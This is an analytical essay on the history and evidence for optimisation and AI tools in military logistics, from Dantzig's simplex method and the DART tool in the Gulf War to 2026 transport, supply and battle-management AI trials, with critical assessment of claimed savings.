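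Until then, military planners had seldom stated an overall objective. Senior officers issued ground rules, and their staffs looked for a plan that followed those rules. Dantzig thought they worked this way because nobody could compute the best plan anyway. In his example, there are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, far too many for any computer to compare one by one. Cottle notes that the use of an objective function in military planning was new in 1947, although the idea itself was older.

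Dantzig's *simplex method* avoids comparing every plan. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and if there is a best plan, at least one corner of the shape is a best plan. The method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is an improvement. In the example with three ships, the change from the obvious plan to the best one is a single step of this kind. Each ton of B's cargo that replaces a ton of A's at North saves one ton-day, and the step ends when all 10,000 tons have changed places.

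When Dantzig presented linear programming to economists and statisticians in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered that people should use the method only where its axioms hold. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, but said that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations planners meet.

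Early computers could solve only small problems. In 1951, the SEAC computer took 18 hours to solve an Air Force deployment model with 48 equations and 71 variables. The UNIVAC that the Air Force installed in the Pentagon's basement in 1952 could handle 250 equations and 500 variables. For larger problems, the SCOOP team used "triangular" models, which calculate each quantity from those before it. For example, the number of flights might determine the amount of fuel needed, which would then determine the number of tankers. These models could cover 25,000 activities over 36 periods, but they only calculated what a given plan would need and did not search for the best plan.

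This limit matters for accounts of the Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949, in which Western aircraft supplied the city during a Soviet blockade. The SCOOP team modelled the airlift, but Vahrenkamp (2023) argues in *Mathematical Management* that the model neither prepared nor managed the operation, and that the computers of the time could hardly have solved its 3,600 variables. Vahrenkamp is a stern critic of the whole field and mistakenly places SCOOP at RAND, but Mary Baldwin's *Listening to Reason* (2014), an article about a book on the period, also says that a lack of computing capacity kept the models from optimising the airlift. The popular story that linear programming optimised the transport appears in a University of Virginia course handout, which puts the city's needs at about 5,000 tons a day. SCOOP's study was probably more useful as a demonstration than for running the airlift.

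Practical military uses came later. Manne (1956), in *Costs and benefits in mathematical programming*, applied linear programming to the monthly plans of the US Military Air Transport Service, partly to revise them faster when conditions changed. *Programming the Procurement of Airlift and Sealift Forces* described a model for finding the cheapest mix of aircraft, ships and supplies stored abroad that could meet a range of possible crises. The US Army used this model in its studies of how much transport to buy, so the same mathematics could help with decisions about capacity as well as schedules.

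### Programs that write battle plans

A linear program calculates how much of each activity to do, but somebody has to list the possible activities first. The list is easy to write for the transport problem, because every activity is a ship going to a port. For an order such as "seize the bridge", the planner must first work out that scouts have to find the defenders, artillery has to fire on them and engineers have to clear the mines.

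*Hierarchical planners* use rules that replace a general task with more specific ones, and apply them until they reach actions that particular units can carry out. *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes SOCAP, an early military prototype of such a planner. SOCAP combined a general planning program, SIPE-2, with a colour map to produce *courses of action*, the candidate plans that a staff offers its commander.

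A later system, CADET, planned battles in more detail. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explained that they passed over SIPE-2 because it had only limited links to scheduling and no built-in reasoning about an enemy. CADET starts from a commander's sketch with 2 to 20 main tasks and expands it into as many as 500 actions. It adds 10 to 20 actions at a time, and after each batch it assigns units and times, finds routes, and estimates losses and supplies used. This takes about 20 seconds in total on a laptop.

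The program looks for likely enemy reactions. When one friendly unit passes through another's lines, for example, both are exposed to artillery. CADET checks whether enemy guns are in range, adds their probable fire to the plan, and then adds friendly fire against those guns. It stops there because further moves and countermoves were too uncertain to be worth planning. When a plan breaks a constraint, CADET highlights the problem rather than going back to repair the plan, since officers often knew a way around it or were willing to accept the risk.

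The developers compared CADET with human staffs on five brigade attacks from past US Army exercises. They used the staffs' original planning tables and had CADET produce its own from the same sketches. A retired officer edited CADET's tables, changing no more than 2 or 3 percent of the entries. Each table then appeared in two styles, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four tables without knowing who or what had produced them. A grade of 5 meant typical current quality.

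| | CADET | Human staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, both styles | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Average grade, original style only | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Time per plan | 0.4 person-hours | about 16 person-hours |

Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET matched the staffs, because the difference in grades was not statistically significant. But the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the 36 gradings were split evenly between CADET and the staffs, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a real one-point difference.

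The style of the plans may have affected the scores more than the planner did. The averages of the four sets ranged from 3.9 to 5.0. The human plans averaged 4.4 overall but 3.9 in their original form, so the copies with corrected spelling and standard abbreviations must have averaged about 5, although their content was the same. With so few gradings, this difference could also be due to chance.

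The saving in time is more convincing, though CADET was about 40 times faster, not the "almost two orders of magnitude" that its developers reported. People who had seen similar exercises estimated the staffs' time at 16 hours, and CADET's time leaves out entering the sketch. Even if both figures are off by a factor of two in CADET's favour, it was still about ten times faster. In a second experiment, a team of officers using CADET and other aids also finished much sooner than a team working by hand, with plans of comparable quality. Neither experiment tested whether the plans would have worked in battle.

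### Language models and solvers

All these methods need someone to translate the problem into terms the software can handle. Klein reports that when Air Force-funded researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology first used linear programming to blend aviation fuel, the calculations needed "the services of a trained professional mathematician at each stage". CADET's developers found that, of all the knowledge in the system, the rules for breaking down tasks took the most work to write and maintain.

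A language model can do much of this translation. A planner might ask in ordinary words for the brigade's equipment to reach the theatre by day 20, or as soon as possible after that. The model identifies the decisions, the objective and the constraints, and writes them as code. It also writes queries that fetch cargo weights and sailing times from a database. A *solver*, a conventional program for optimisation problems, then searches for the best plan. If no plan meets all the constraints, the model can list the ones that conflict so that the planner can choose which to relax.

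The division of labour makes sense because a language model that writes a schedule directly may overlook a port's limit somewhere in a long list. A working solver returns only plans that obey every constraint in the code. But the code may not match the request, or the data may be wrong. The brigade's three ships show how such errors play out:

| Error | What the solver reports | What is true |
|---|---|---|
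| The code leaves out North's limit | 16,000 ton-days, with all cargo going to North | North can unload only 10,000 of the 24,000 tons |
| The data have ship B reaching South on day 21, not 23 | 30,000 ton-days, with A at North and B at South | That plan costs 50,000 |
| The code treats day 20 as an absolute deadline | No feasible plan | A plan with 40,000 ton-days of lateness exists |
| The code leaves out South's limit | 40,000 ton-days | The answer and the plan are both correct |

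Leaving out a constraint can never make the reported result worse, and often makes it look better. A planner who compares several drafts and picks the one with the least lateness will therefore tend to pick one that is missing a constraint.

The last error in the table is the hardest to notice because South receives only 14,000 tons in the best plan, so its limit makes no difference. When North closes, the same code produces a plan that totals 70,000 ton-days and sends South 4,000 tons more than it can unload. This kind of work is commonly graded by comparing the solver's final number with a reference answer, which would give the faulty code full marks. A better test is to change the data and solve again, as with the closed port.

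### Freight, relief and war

Most users of these methods have long been civilians. Oil companies took up linear programming in the early 1950s to blend petrol, and Dantzig wrote that commercial uses "soon eclipsed" the military ones. *The Allocation of Aircraft to Routes* (Ferguson and Dantzig, 1956) assigned an airline's planes to maximize profit when passenger numbers were uncertain. Airlines later used related models to schedule crews, and manufacturers now use them to coordinate suppliers at hundreds of sites.

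Civilian methods have also moved back into the armed forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Nomination of the United States Air Force for the 2017 INFORMS Prize* (2017) credits a project-scheduling method called Critical Chain with cutting the overhaul of its largest cargo plane from 360 days to 160, which put five more planes back in service. Because the document is a prize nomination, it presents the success in a good light. The Air Force employed about 1,400 specialists in this kind of analysis, so a language model would probably add less there than in a force with none.

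Military planning differs from freight planning mainly because it has to account for an enemy. CADET, for example, needed rules about counter-battery fire. But its general method was not specific to war, and its developers also built an exploratory version for disaster response. In the transport problem, the enemy may appear only as a port that has stopped working, which could also happen in a storm.

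Every number in the example with three ships can stay the same if the cargo is tents and flour for earthquake victims instead of the brigade's tanks. A model that can schedule the relief shipment can therefore schedule the brigade's, and a user can hide the military purpose just by leaving out the word "brigade".

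## DART in the Gulf War and the claim that it repaid AI research

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, is probably the most famous use of AI in military logistics. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for it, and American planners used it during the deployment to the Gulf in the winter of 1990–91. Documents from the time support a more modest account of its savings than the often-repeated claim that it saved enough money to repay thirty years of government spending on AI research.

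### No plan on the shelf

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the American command responsible for the Middle East had only a draft plan, partly rehearsed in July. The conferences to build the plan's deployment database were not due until November 1990 and February 1991, according to the RAND study *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993). Troops began to move within a week of the invasion, so the staffs had to write the plan while carrying it out. During the first 96 hours, generals made the decisions, mostly by telephone, and made many major ones before anyone had entered the relevant data into a computer.

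Planners were supposed to work in JOPES, the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System. In 1990 it was two older systems patched together under a common interface, one for writing plans in peacetime and one for tracking deployments. Their files were incompatible, although JOPES's supporters had advertised for years that it would unite the two.

Operators typed most entries one line at a time. The system did very little to check for errors and gave the data little protection. The American headquarters for Europe once added dates and locations to its copy of the database while the Army's European headquarters was adding units and cargo to another copy. The Army loaded its copy second, which erased everything the other headquarters had entered.

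JOPES also made it hard to record events that departed from the plan. If a ship broke down and another took its cargo, the only way to record the change was to alter the plan to match. Units were supposed to confirm their passengers and cargo five days before a flight, but many were still receiving people and equipment as they boarded. The Air Force's transport command ended up telephoning each unit a couple of days ahead to ask if it would be ready.

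Even so, Stucker and Kameny thought the deployment would have taken substantially longer without JOPES. By the end of August, planners had a useful database, which they had built in 15 to 20 days.

Some mistakes had little to do with software. Before President Bush announced a second wave of deployments on 8 November, somebody asked USTRANSCOM, the transport command, whether it could move two heavy divisions and other forces from Germany to Saudi Arabia by 15 January. It said yes, assuming the move would start at once. The move started several weeks later, and many cargoes arrived several weeks after the deadline. A faster program would have produced the same wrong answer, unless its speed had led someone to try a later starting date.

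### From database to graph

DART's developers, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), give the fullest account of it in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, a report by the research company BBN. DART ran on a desktop workstation with 64 megabytes of memory. A planner first loaded a deployment database from JOPES, over a direct link or from magnetic tape.

The planner then used menus to find entries, such as all the loads due at a certain port after a certain day. DART turned the menu choices into a database query. The planner could change many of the resulting entries with a single command, for instance to send all the loads through a different port.

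DART also had nearly thirty ready-made searches for common errors. These searches found entries with dates missing or in the wrong order, loads with the same departure and arrival port, cargo marked to go by air but too large for an aircraft, and units with more passengers than their authorised strength. The developers took these checks from existing JOPES error reports.

Next, the planner listed how many ships and aircraft of each type would be available, where and when, with their speeds and capacities. The planner could also mark the Suez or Panama Canal as closed.

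DART then simulated the deployment with one of two models. RAPIDSIM, which the Joint Staff had used before DART existed, took the loads in order of priority, which was based mainly on their latest arrival dates. It put each load on whichever ship would deliver it soonest, comparing the fastest free ship with partly loaded ships bound for the same port. If the whole load did not fit, RAPIDSIM repeated the process with the rest of the load.

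The other model, PFE, went through the deployment day by day. It had to decide how long a half-empty ship should wait for more cargo. If the planner set the minimum load at 75 percent, the model used these rules:

| Days since loading began | The ship sails if it is |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | at least 98% full |
| 2–3 | at least 75% full |
| 4 | at least 37.5% full |
| 5 | at least 25% full |
| 6–10 | at least 10% full |
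| More than 10 | not completely empty |

A ship that was 30 percent full would therefore wait on the fourth day and sail on the fifth.

The results came out as reports and graphs. The most useful graph for spotting trouble was probably a scatter plot with a dot for each load, showing its latest acceptable arrival date against its predicted arrival date. Loads on the diagonal line were predicted to arrive exactly on time. The planner could click on a late load to see what it contained, then change the plan and run the model again.

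Berliner and colleagues wrote that running a model and acting on the results had often taken days but now took minutes. Their design targets were for a staff to compare three courses of action within two hours, and to edit and refine a medium-sized database of about 7,000 entries within six.

### How much of it was AI

Unlike a linear program, neither model searched for the best schedule. In the earlier example with three ships, a rule that always picks the earliest arrival within the ports' limits would produce the obvious plan. A DART user could find the better plan only by thinking to swap ships A and B and trying it.

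The part of DART closest to AI planning was a component meant to turn a short list of major forces into a full deployment database. By December 1992, almost two years after the war, the developers had still not integrated it.

They acknowledged that the functions DART supported "are not new capabilities". In their view, military planners mainly lacked the modern workstations, relational databases and graphical screens that businesses and universities already had. DART stored its data in a commercial Oracle database. Its interface used Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, but that doesn't make the interface intelligent. Stucker and Kameny likewise described DART as assembled from off-the-shelf hardware and software.

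The wartime version of DART was mostly a database with a good interface, some error checks and two simulators. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, an online encyclopedia article, gives a misleading picture of that version by saying that the program used "intelligent agents". AI researchers helped build it and brought their habit of making quick prototypes, but much of the gain over JOPES came from ordinary computing that the armed forces had been slow to buy.

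How much DART helped therefore depends on the alternative. Its advantage over JOPES in 1990 was large, but its advantage over a commercial database and a competent programmer might have been small. By 1992 planners also had JFAST, another transport model, and Berliner and colleagues credited both programs with making quick replanning possible.

### When DART arrived

Accounts disagree about whether DART was ready during Desert Shield, the build-up that began in August 1990, or only for Desert Storm, the fighting that began in January 1991. According to the encyclopedia article, the developers delivered it at the start of Desert Storm, after eight weeks' work. Berliner and colleagues list documents that suggest an earlier date.

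| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May 1990 | Major Steve Cross proposes a DARPA programme on planning in crises |
| 7 August 1990 | The deployment begins |
| 30 October 1990 | USTRANSCOM publishes its concept for using DART |
| 8 November 1990 | President Bush announces the second wave of deployments |
| 16 November 1990 | The developers date DART's first user manual and test report |
| 17 January 1991 | The air war begins |
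| 24 February 1991 | The ground war begins |
| 15 March 1991 | The developers date the manual for "Build 1" |

The developers did most of the work on DART in the autumn of 1990, and planners at USTRANSCOM and the European headquarters used it that winter. Stucker and Kameny mention that USTRANSCOM sent a team to Europe to help with DART soon after the President's announcement. DART was therefore in use, at least as a prototype, well before the air war. The later dating may come from the formal progress reviews, which began on 10 January 1991, or from confusion between the names of the two operations.

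Other accounts give the development time as ten weeks, which also fits an autumn start. Either way, development was quick for military software. Planners told the programmers what they needed, tried each version and reported faults, instead of writing a long specification and waiting years for the product.

The date limits how much of the deployment DART could have influenced. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a review for Congress of USTRANSCOM's performance, gives monthly figures that can be grouped as follows:

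| | Dry cargo by sea (short tons) | Troops by air |
|---|---|---|
| August–November 1990 | 1,203,503 | 199,446 |
| December 1990 | 447,517 | 105,413 |
| January–February 1991 | 1,437,701 | 177,657 |
| March 1991 | 301,426 | 10,983 |

The fighting ended on 28 February, so the March cargo came too late to affect it. DART could have affected at most 56 percent of the sea cargo in the table before the war ended if planners had it from December, or 42 percent if they had it only from January.

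The true share was surely lower, because loads also moved under plans that nobody had run through DART. Stucker and Kameny describe rather modest uses. DART helped planners track how many ships the second wave would need, and it made convenient daily backups of parts of the deployment database.

Users at both headquarters also valued DART's error checks. When DART revealed a mistake, they corrected it there and then again by hand in JOPES, because they feared that copying the data across would overwrite good entries. This extra work must have used up some of the time that DART saved.

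### Late ships and unknown cargo

GAO found that during much of the deployment, deliveries ran up to three weeks later than commanders had requested. This was partly due to a shortage of working ships. Thirty percent of the ships requested from the reserve fleet sailed ten or more days late, and one of the eight fast cargo ships broke down and needed a major overhaul. Planners could use DART to see how a missing ship would affect the schedule, but they still had to find a replacement.

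Other delays came from bad planning or bad data. Some ports received ships that could not carry the waiting cargo, so officials called in lower-priority equipment to fill them. One division arrived with more equipment than its authorised list showed, so too few ships had been sent for it. Aircraft sat idle because bases could not handle the scheduled flow. A program like DART could have helped with some of this by comparing loads with ships and ports in advance, but someone would still have had to count the division's equipment to correct its list.

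The data were still imperfect at the end. Army units in Europe measured their vehicles for the second wave, and clerks then spent five days retyping the measurements into JOPES. USTRANSCOM's team told Stucker and Kameny that the early estimates were still off by about a million square feet of cargo, or 5 to 10 percent.

Cargo was also hard to identify once it had left. Popular histories say that soldiers had to open tens of thousands of shipping containers to find out what was inside, though the number is difficult to trace to an official count. Reports from the time describe problems that could have led to this. GAO found that some cargo was mislabelled and that much of it carried the top priority code. At Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, rations and publications were treated the same as critical spare parts for Army helicopters. Stucker and Kameny note that without advance information,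 a receiving crew had to wait for a ship or aircraft to arrive and then examine its cargo.

Too much information could be as bad as too little. Later in the deployment, crews scanned a bar code on each piece of equipment as they loaded it, and the Army sent the complete list to the port of arrival. The staff there reportedly had no time to search it and needed a summary by unit. DART could summarise the planned loads this way, but it would not have shown which container held the radio batteries.

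The Americans partly made up for this by sending more of everything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* describes the 1991 supply system as building up "mountains of supplies" so that troops would not run out. That is wasteful, but it works if there is enough time and shipping.

Because Iraq did not attack, USTRANSCOM had more than six months, by GAO's count, to overcome its early problems and deliver the forces. DART did not yet exist in August, when a delay would have been most dangerous. By the time planners had it, the defending force was in place and the Americans could choose when to attack. DART may have brought the offensive forward or made it cheaper to prepare, but there is no good evidence that it affected who won.

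The Army's later plans suggest that ships and aircraft remained the tighter limit. According to Hamilton, whose thesis covers VII Corps' 90-day move from Germany, the Army wanted to be able to deploy three divisions in 30 days. In January 1993, its chief of staff thought it could deploy one and a half. To close the gap, the Army looked to new cargo aircraft, faster ships and equipment stored abroad. But Hamilton argued that even with these, managing movements well would be the key to saving time. His evidence concerned the journey from barracks to the European ports, whereas DART's two simulators modelled the later journey by sea or air.

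### The payback claim

The claim that DART repaid AI research exists in at least three versions:

| Account | Whose spending DART repaid | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department report of 1994, as cited by Tate | All US government spending on AI over 30 years | During Desert Shield and Desert Storm |
| Victor Reis, as quoted by Hedberg in 2002 | DARPA's spending on AI over 30 years | Within a few months |
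| Encyclopedia article | DARPA's spending on AI over 30 years | By 1995 |

The Commerce Department's version reached AI researchers through *Smart Planning* (Tate 1996), the introduction to a volume of papers from the DARPA programme that produced DART. The journalist Sara Hedberg quoted Reis, DARPA's director during the war, in an article about the program. These people were well placed to know about DART, but Reis and the researchers also had an interest in its success.

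DARPA was the largest sponsor of American AI research but not the only one, so repaying the whole government would take more money than repaying DARPA. If the savings took until 1995 to repay the research, they would also include several years of peacetime use, so the claim about the war would be weaker.

Tate gives no calculation, and nobody seems to have published one, but the saving required can be estimated. DARPA's biggest AI effort of the 1980s, the Strategic Computing programme, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, although much of that went on chips and computers. If all of DARPA's AI research over the thirty years had also cost $1 billion, then to repay it during the war DART would have had to save about $530 on every ton of dry cargo that went by sea from December to February, including cargo it had nothing to do with.

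Savings on staff time could have covered only a small part of the total. If DART had freed 200 planners for six months, at a cost of $100,000 a year each, it would have saved $10 million, or 1 percent. The rest would have to come from chartering fewer ships, flying fewer flights, or being ready sooner. Savings on ships and flights should have shown up in the accounts. The value of being ready sooner could have been enormous if a faster deployment had prevented an Iraqi attack, but DART came too late for that.

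DART may well have repaid its own planning programme, which is much easier to believe than the claim that it repaid AI research as a whole. Tate puts the programme's whole budget at about $66 million from 1989 to 1998. DART would have covered this by saving $35 on each of the same tons, or by saving less per ton over several years of use.

Even if DART saved a large sum, it would be unclear how much of the credit belonged to AI. If the savings came from quicker access to a commercial database, they were due as much to database research, and to letting planners sit next to programmers, as to AI. The payback claim is therefore weak evidence about the value of AI research, but it is still a sign that planners had badly needed better software.

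### DARPA's weapons projects

DARPA organised the Strategic Computing programme around military demonstrations that sounded more exciting than DART. The Army was to get a vehicle that could drive itself, fighter pilots an electronic adviser, and the Navy a system for planning battles at sea. The vehicle followed a test road in Colorado but was far from able to scout a battlefield, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The pilots' adviser worked in simulators and never entered service. The Navy's system, which was closer to staff work, reached trials at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet.

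DART started later than the work on driverless vehicles, cost far less and was useful within months. Its task was easier because its data was already in a database, a human planner checked every result, and a mistake usually meant running the model again. A driverless vehicle has to recognise obstacles such as ditches from camera images in time to avoid them. This contrast suggests that general uplift may arrive sooner than weapons-specific uplift when both depend on the same immature technology. But it is only one case, and people remember DART because it worked. The work on driverless vehicles also contributed, much later, to self-driving cars.

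DARPA's AI weapons were not ready in 1991, but its other weapons research had produced important results. In the foreword to a review of its technologies, the agency begins its examples from the Gulf War with the F-117 stealth fighter and JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. DARPA has to defend its budget, so it would naturally mention famous aircraft first.

### DART's successors

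BBN went on to build JADE, a program that drew up deployment plans using a library of earlier ones. JADE was closer to AI than DART had been, because it suggested parts of the plan itself. In 1999 it was still a prototype, and the armed forces were still using JOPES for real deployments. DARPA had begun a bigger effort in 1996, with a budget of about $80 million. *The DARPA advanced logistics project* describes the kind of system logisticians wanted by then, which would track supplies, detect changes as they happened and replan.

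The US Air Force later paid for a tool much like DART. According to Breaking Defense (2024), General Mike Minihan asked a retired general, Paul Selva, whether AI could make airlift planning easier and faster. Selva co-founded a company, DEFCON AI, which developed a planning program called ARTIV over two years with $7.5 million in small-business contracts. Up to 100 users received the first full version in the summer of 2024, almost 34 years after the first DART manual.

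## AI in transport and supply commands

In 1990, planners and programmers worked side by side and had DART, a logistics planning tool, running within weeks. USTRANSCOM, the US military's transport command, worked in much the same way during the 2026 war with Iran, but with AI tools and a one-day deadline.

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Transcom moved data scientists and engineers from their own building onto the floor of its operations centre, where operators could bring them problems directly. Vincent (2026) interviewed Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Samuelson had told the team to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours and then improve it as operators commented. The team made roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks, and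 the command was still using some of them that autumn.

Samuelson described two of the tools in some detail:

| | Cable reader | Daily summary |
|---|---|---|
| User | The command's political adviser | The commander, General Randall Reed |
| Takes in | State Department cables, hundreds of pages of them | The last 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows |
| Produces | Reports and answers about cables that affect transport, such as new limits on bases or overflight | An account of what moved and how much of it was late |
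| Earlier method | People read the cables | Four or five people worked for hours |
| Time now | Runs as the cables arrive | About 15 seconds |

If "hours" means three hours, the daily summary saves 12 to 15 hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs. That is a small saving for a large headquarters, but a commander who can get an answer in 15 seconds can also ask for an update later in the day. The 15 seconds don't include checking the answer, and a wrong count of late flights would be harder to notice once nobody compiles the figures by hand. All these numbers are estimates by the official in charge of the project, not measurements.

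The apps ran on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It already combined flight paths, ship trackers, satellite images and classified intelligence, so the programmers did not have to spend their 24 hours connecting databases or setting up a secure place to run the code. Samuelson called Maven the most powerful tool available for this. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI, from Maven's data and from how people were seated.

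Maven also uses computer vision to find potential military targets. It has over 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A cargo planner and a targeting officer can therefore work on the same platform, and only their tasks distinguish logistics help from weapons help.

DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) is an earlier account of the war. After Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and attacked American bases, the command rerouted aircraft and other transport through different ports and airfields and spread its fuel over more storage sites. Reed said that "some 'smart' systems of various kinds" gave the commands involved a common picture and helped them develop options faster. But he also said that the command had spent a year and a half preparing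 its networks, never relied on a single route, and sent extra people and equipment to the region. Those measures would have helped regardless of the software, and Reed gave no figures separating their effects from those of AI.

### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies American forces with fuel, food, spare parts and medical goods. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously. "Agentic" usually describes software in which an AI model chooses its own next steps.

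Most of these bots may be simpler than that. Ten months earlier, *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), an article by the agency's staff, also counted "nearly 200 automations" but called them robotic process automation. Such programs follow fixed rules to copy data between systems, fill in forms and send standard messages, and they need no AI model. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a set of them at the branch that supplies weapon parts. They notify suppliers, fetch proofs of delivery, write reports and tidy up records after a contract award. In August 2026, the general in charge of the agency's new centre for AI adoption still spoke of AI agents "running in the background" as a further step (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). The agency has probably renamed many of its old bots, perhaps after adding AI to some of them.

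The agency uses the bots daily and has published estimates of the time they save. Molinaro gives a figure of 300,000 working hours a year. At 2,000 hours per person, that is the work of 150 people, less than 1 percent of the agency's more than 20,000 employees. Skelton's branch estimated a saving of about 18,000 hours on more than 75,000 records, or about 14 minutes per record, which is believable for copying data by hand. But both figures depend on the agency's guess at how long a person would have taken, and building and maintaining the bots also takes staff time.

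The new centre's first projects also include ordinary data work. It wants staff to see every item in every warehouse, down to the bin, on one screen. They could already find this information, but only by looking in several systems. As with DART, much of the gain may come from bringing the data together.

Leaders of the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) have been fairly cautious about AI. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told an industry audience that "not every problem is an AI problem" (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). At the same conference, agency leaders said that AI could help with a wartime surge in supplies only if strong supply chains and a strong industrial base supported it.

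### Tools for planning supply

Several American commands are trying more ambitious tools that recommend what to move, buy or store:

| Tool | Takes in | Produces | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Supply and transport data from the services and commands | Warnings of shortages and alternative plans | Prototypes under test |
| Manifest, at the Marines' Pacific headquarters | Repair records, stocks, suppliers and delivery times | Plans compared by readiness, cost and risk | Trial, though a few smaller units already use it |
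| Demand analysis at the Army's supply command in the Pacific | Demand at different places and times | Advice on what to store near the front | In use |

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, awarded two contracts for the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool in January 2026. According to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain*, the Defense Logistics Agency and three military commands are testing the prototypes until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of US Northern Command said that a deployment plan has thousands of rows, and that people struggle to see where two movements will conflict. The tool flags these conflicts. It is also meant to find points where supply chains for different goods meet, such as a port whose closure could cut off several of them. Planners will be able to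 simulate such closures in a "sandbox" separate from live data.

Toomey said the AI could assess a disruption and recommend a response in seconds, while people with an Excel spreadsheet would need days or weeks. If Northern Command would otherwise use a spreadsheet, it could gain a lot from the AI. A headquarters with good planning software would gain much less. In 1990, DART could already check a plan for errors and simulate a canal closure. Another program, CADET, wrote battle plans in minutes.

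He also argued that AI judges courses of action more objectively than officers who have put "blood, sweat and tears" into one of them. That is plausible when staff officers wrote the plans, but a tool judging its own plans may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them. For instance, if it had no information about a port's limit, it will approve a plan that exceeds that limit.

The claims about the Marine trial are more precise, but they come from the vendor. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reported that the company Tagup had extended a $2.1 million contract to test its program, Manifest, at the level of the Pacific theatre. Manifest holds data on more than 4 million suppliers and 16 million parts, and users can question it in plain language. The Marines want to know whether it can gather data and compare plans within hours. Gathering the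 data alone can now take days.

Tagup said that its software had cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the materiel handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". Peacetime readiness is weak evidence that such a cut is safe. A unit that uses 60 cases of bandages a month in peacetime could cut its stock from 100 cases to 70 without harm, but it would run short if fighting raised its monthly need to 90.

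Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands the Army's supply force in the Pacific, described a similar problem in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). The Army cannot store everything near the front, so it uses AI to help decide what to put there. Gardner said that much of this work resembles commercial logistics, and he has been asking global companies how they time deliveries and manage warehouses. The AI help he described is almost purely general uplift. His force has also rehearsed landing rocket launchers from a fast new boat, and better stocking would help keep launchers like these supplied.

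Connecting logistics tools to a military network can cost more than building one. DEFCON AI, which developed the airlift planner ARTIV for $7.5 million, has announced a Marine Corps agreement worth up to $115 million over five years. In the first year, the company will receive $20 million to set up the technical foundation for delivering logistics software, get it through security approval and make different vendors' products work together.

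### Speed and viability in the DASH experiments

The clearest comparison of AI with human staffs comes from outside logistics. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments near Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, mostly from companies, built tools for battle managers, who decide during a fight which aircraft or weapons to send against which threat. Crews then worked through simulated problems, and the organisers compared the crews' courses of action with those the tools produced. Matching weapons to targets is a weapons-specific task, but like transport planning, it requires a staff to assign scarce resources quickly.

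In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described a comparison in which an AI produced ten courses of action within about ten seconds, while a human team took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Claude said the AI's plans were not all completely viable. One reported kind of error was choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

The Air Force gave better figures for the third experiment:

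| | Best AI tool | Human crews |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Up to 90% less, or about 2 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

These results may mean that the tools had improved, or that this set of problems suited them better. The comparison also favors the AI, because it sets the best of several tools against the human crews as a whole. The human score seems low for trained crews, perhaps because of the time pressure. A transport staff with a day to plan might do much better, and would gain less from saving 17 minutes.

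Even a 3 percent error rate matters when a tool produces many plans. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 3 percent were unworkable, each tool would have produced about 180 bad plans. No staff could read all 6,000, so they would have to check them with another program or trust the tool's own ranking.

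The Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025) makes a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, which studies COA-GPT, an experimental system that uses a language model to write courses of action. Gallitelli warns staffs against trusting what is easy to count. Morale, surprise and the enemy's reactions are hard to score, so a plan that does well in a test can do badly in a war. This objection is stronger for battle plans than for shipping schedules because, unless the ships are attacked, tons and dates capture most of what matters in shipping.

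### China and Ukraine

Most evidence about the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, concerns what they buy and what researchers promise them. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. Roughly a tenth were for logistics and predicting when equipment needs maintenance, while about a third were for autonomous vehicles. The Chinese air force has worked with commercial delivery companies, and in 2018 it tested their drones for carrying supplies.

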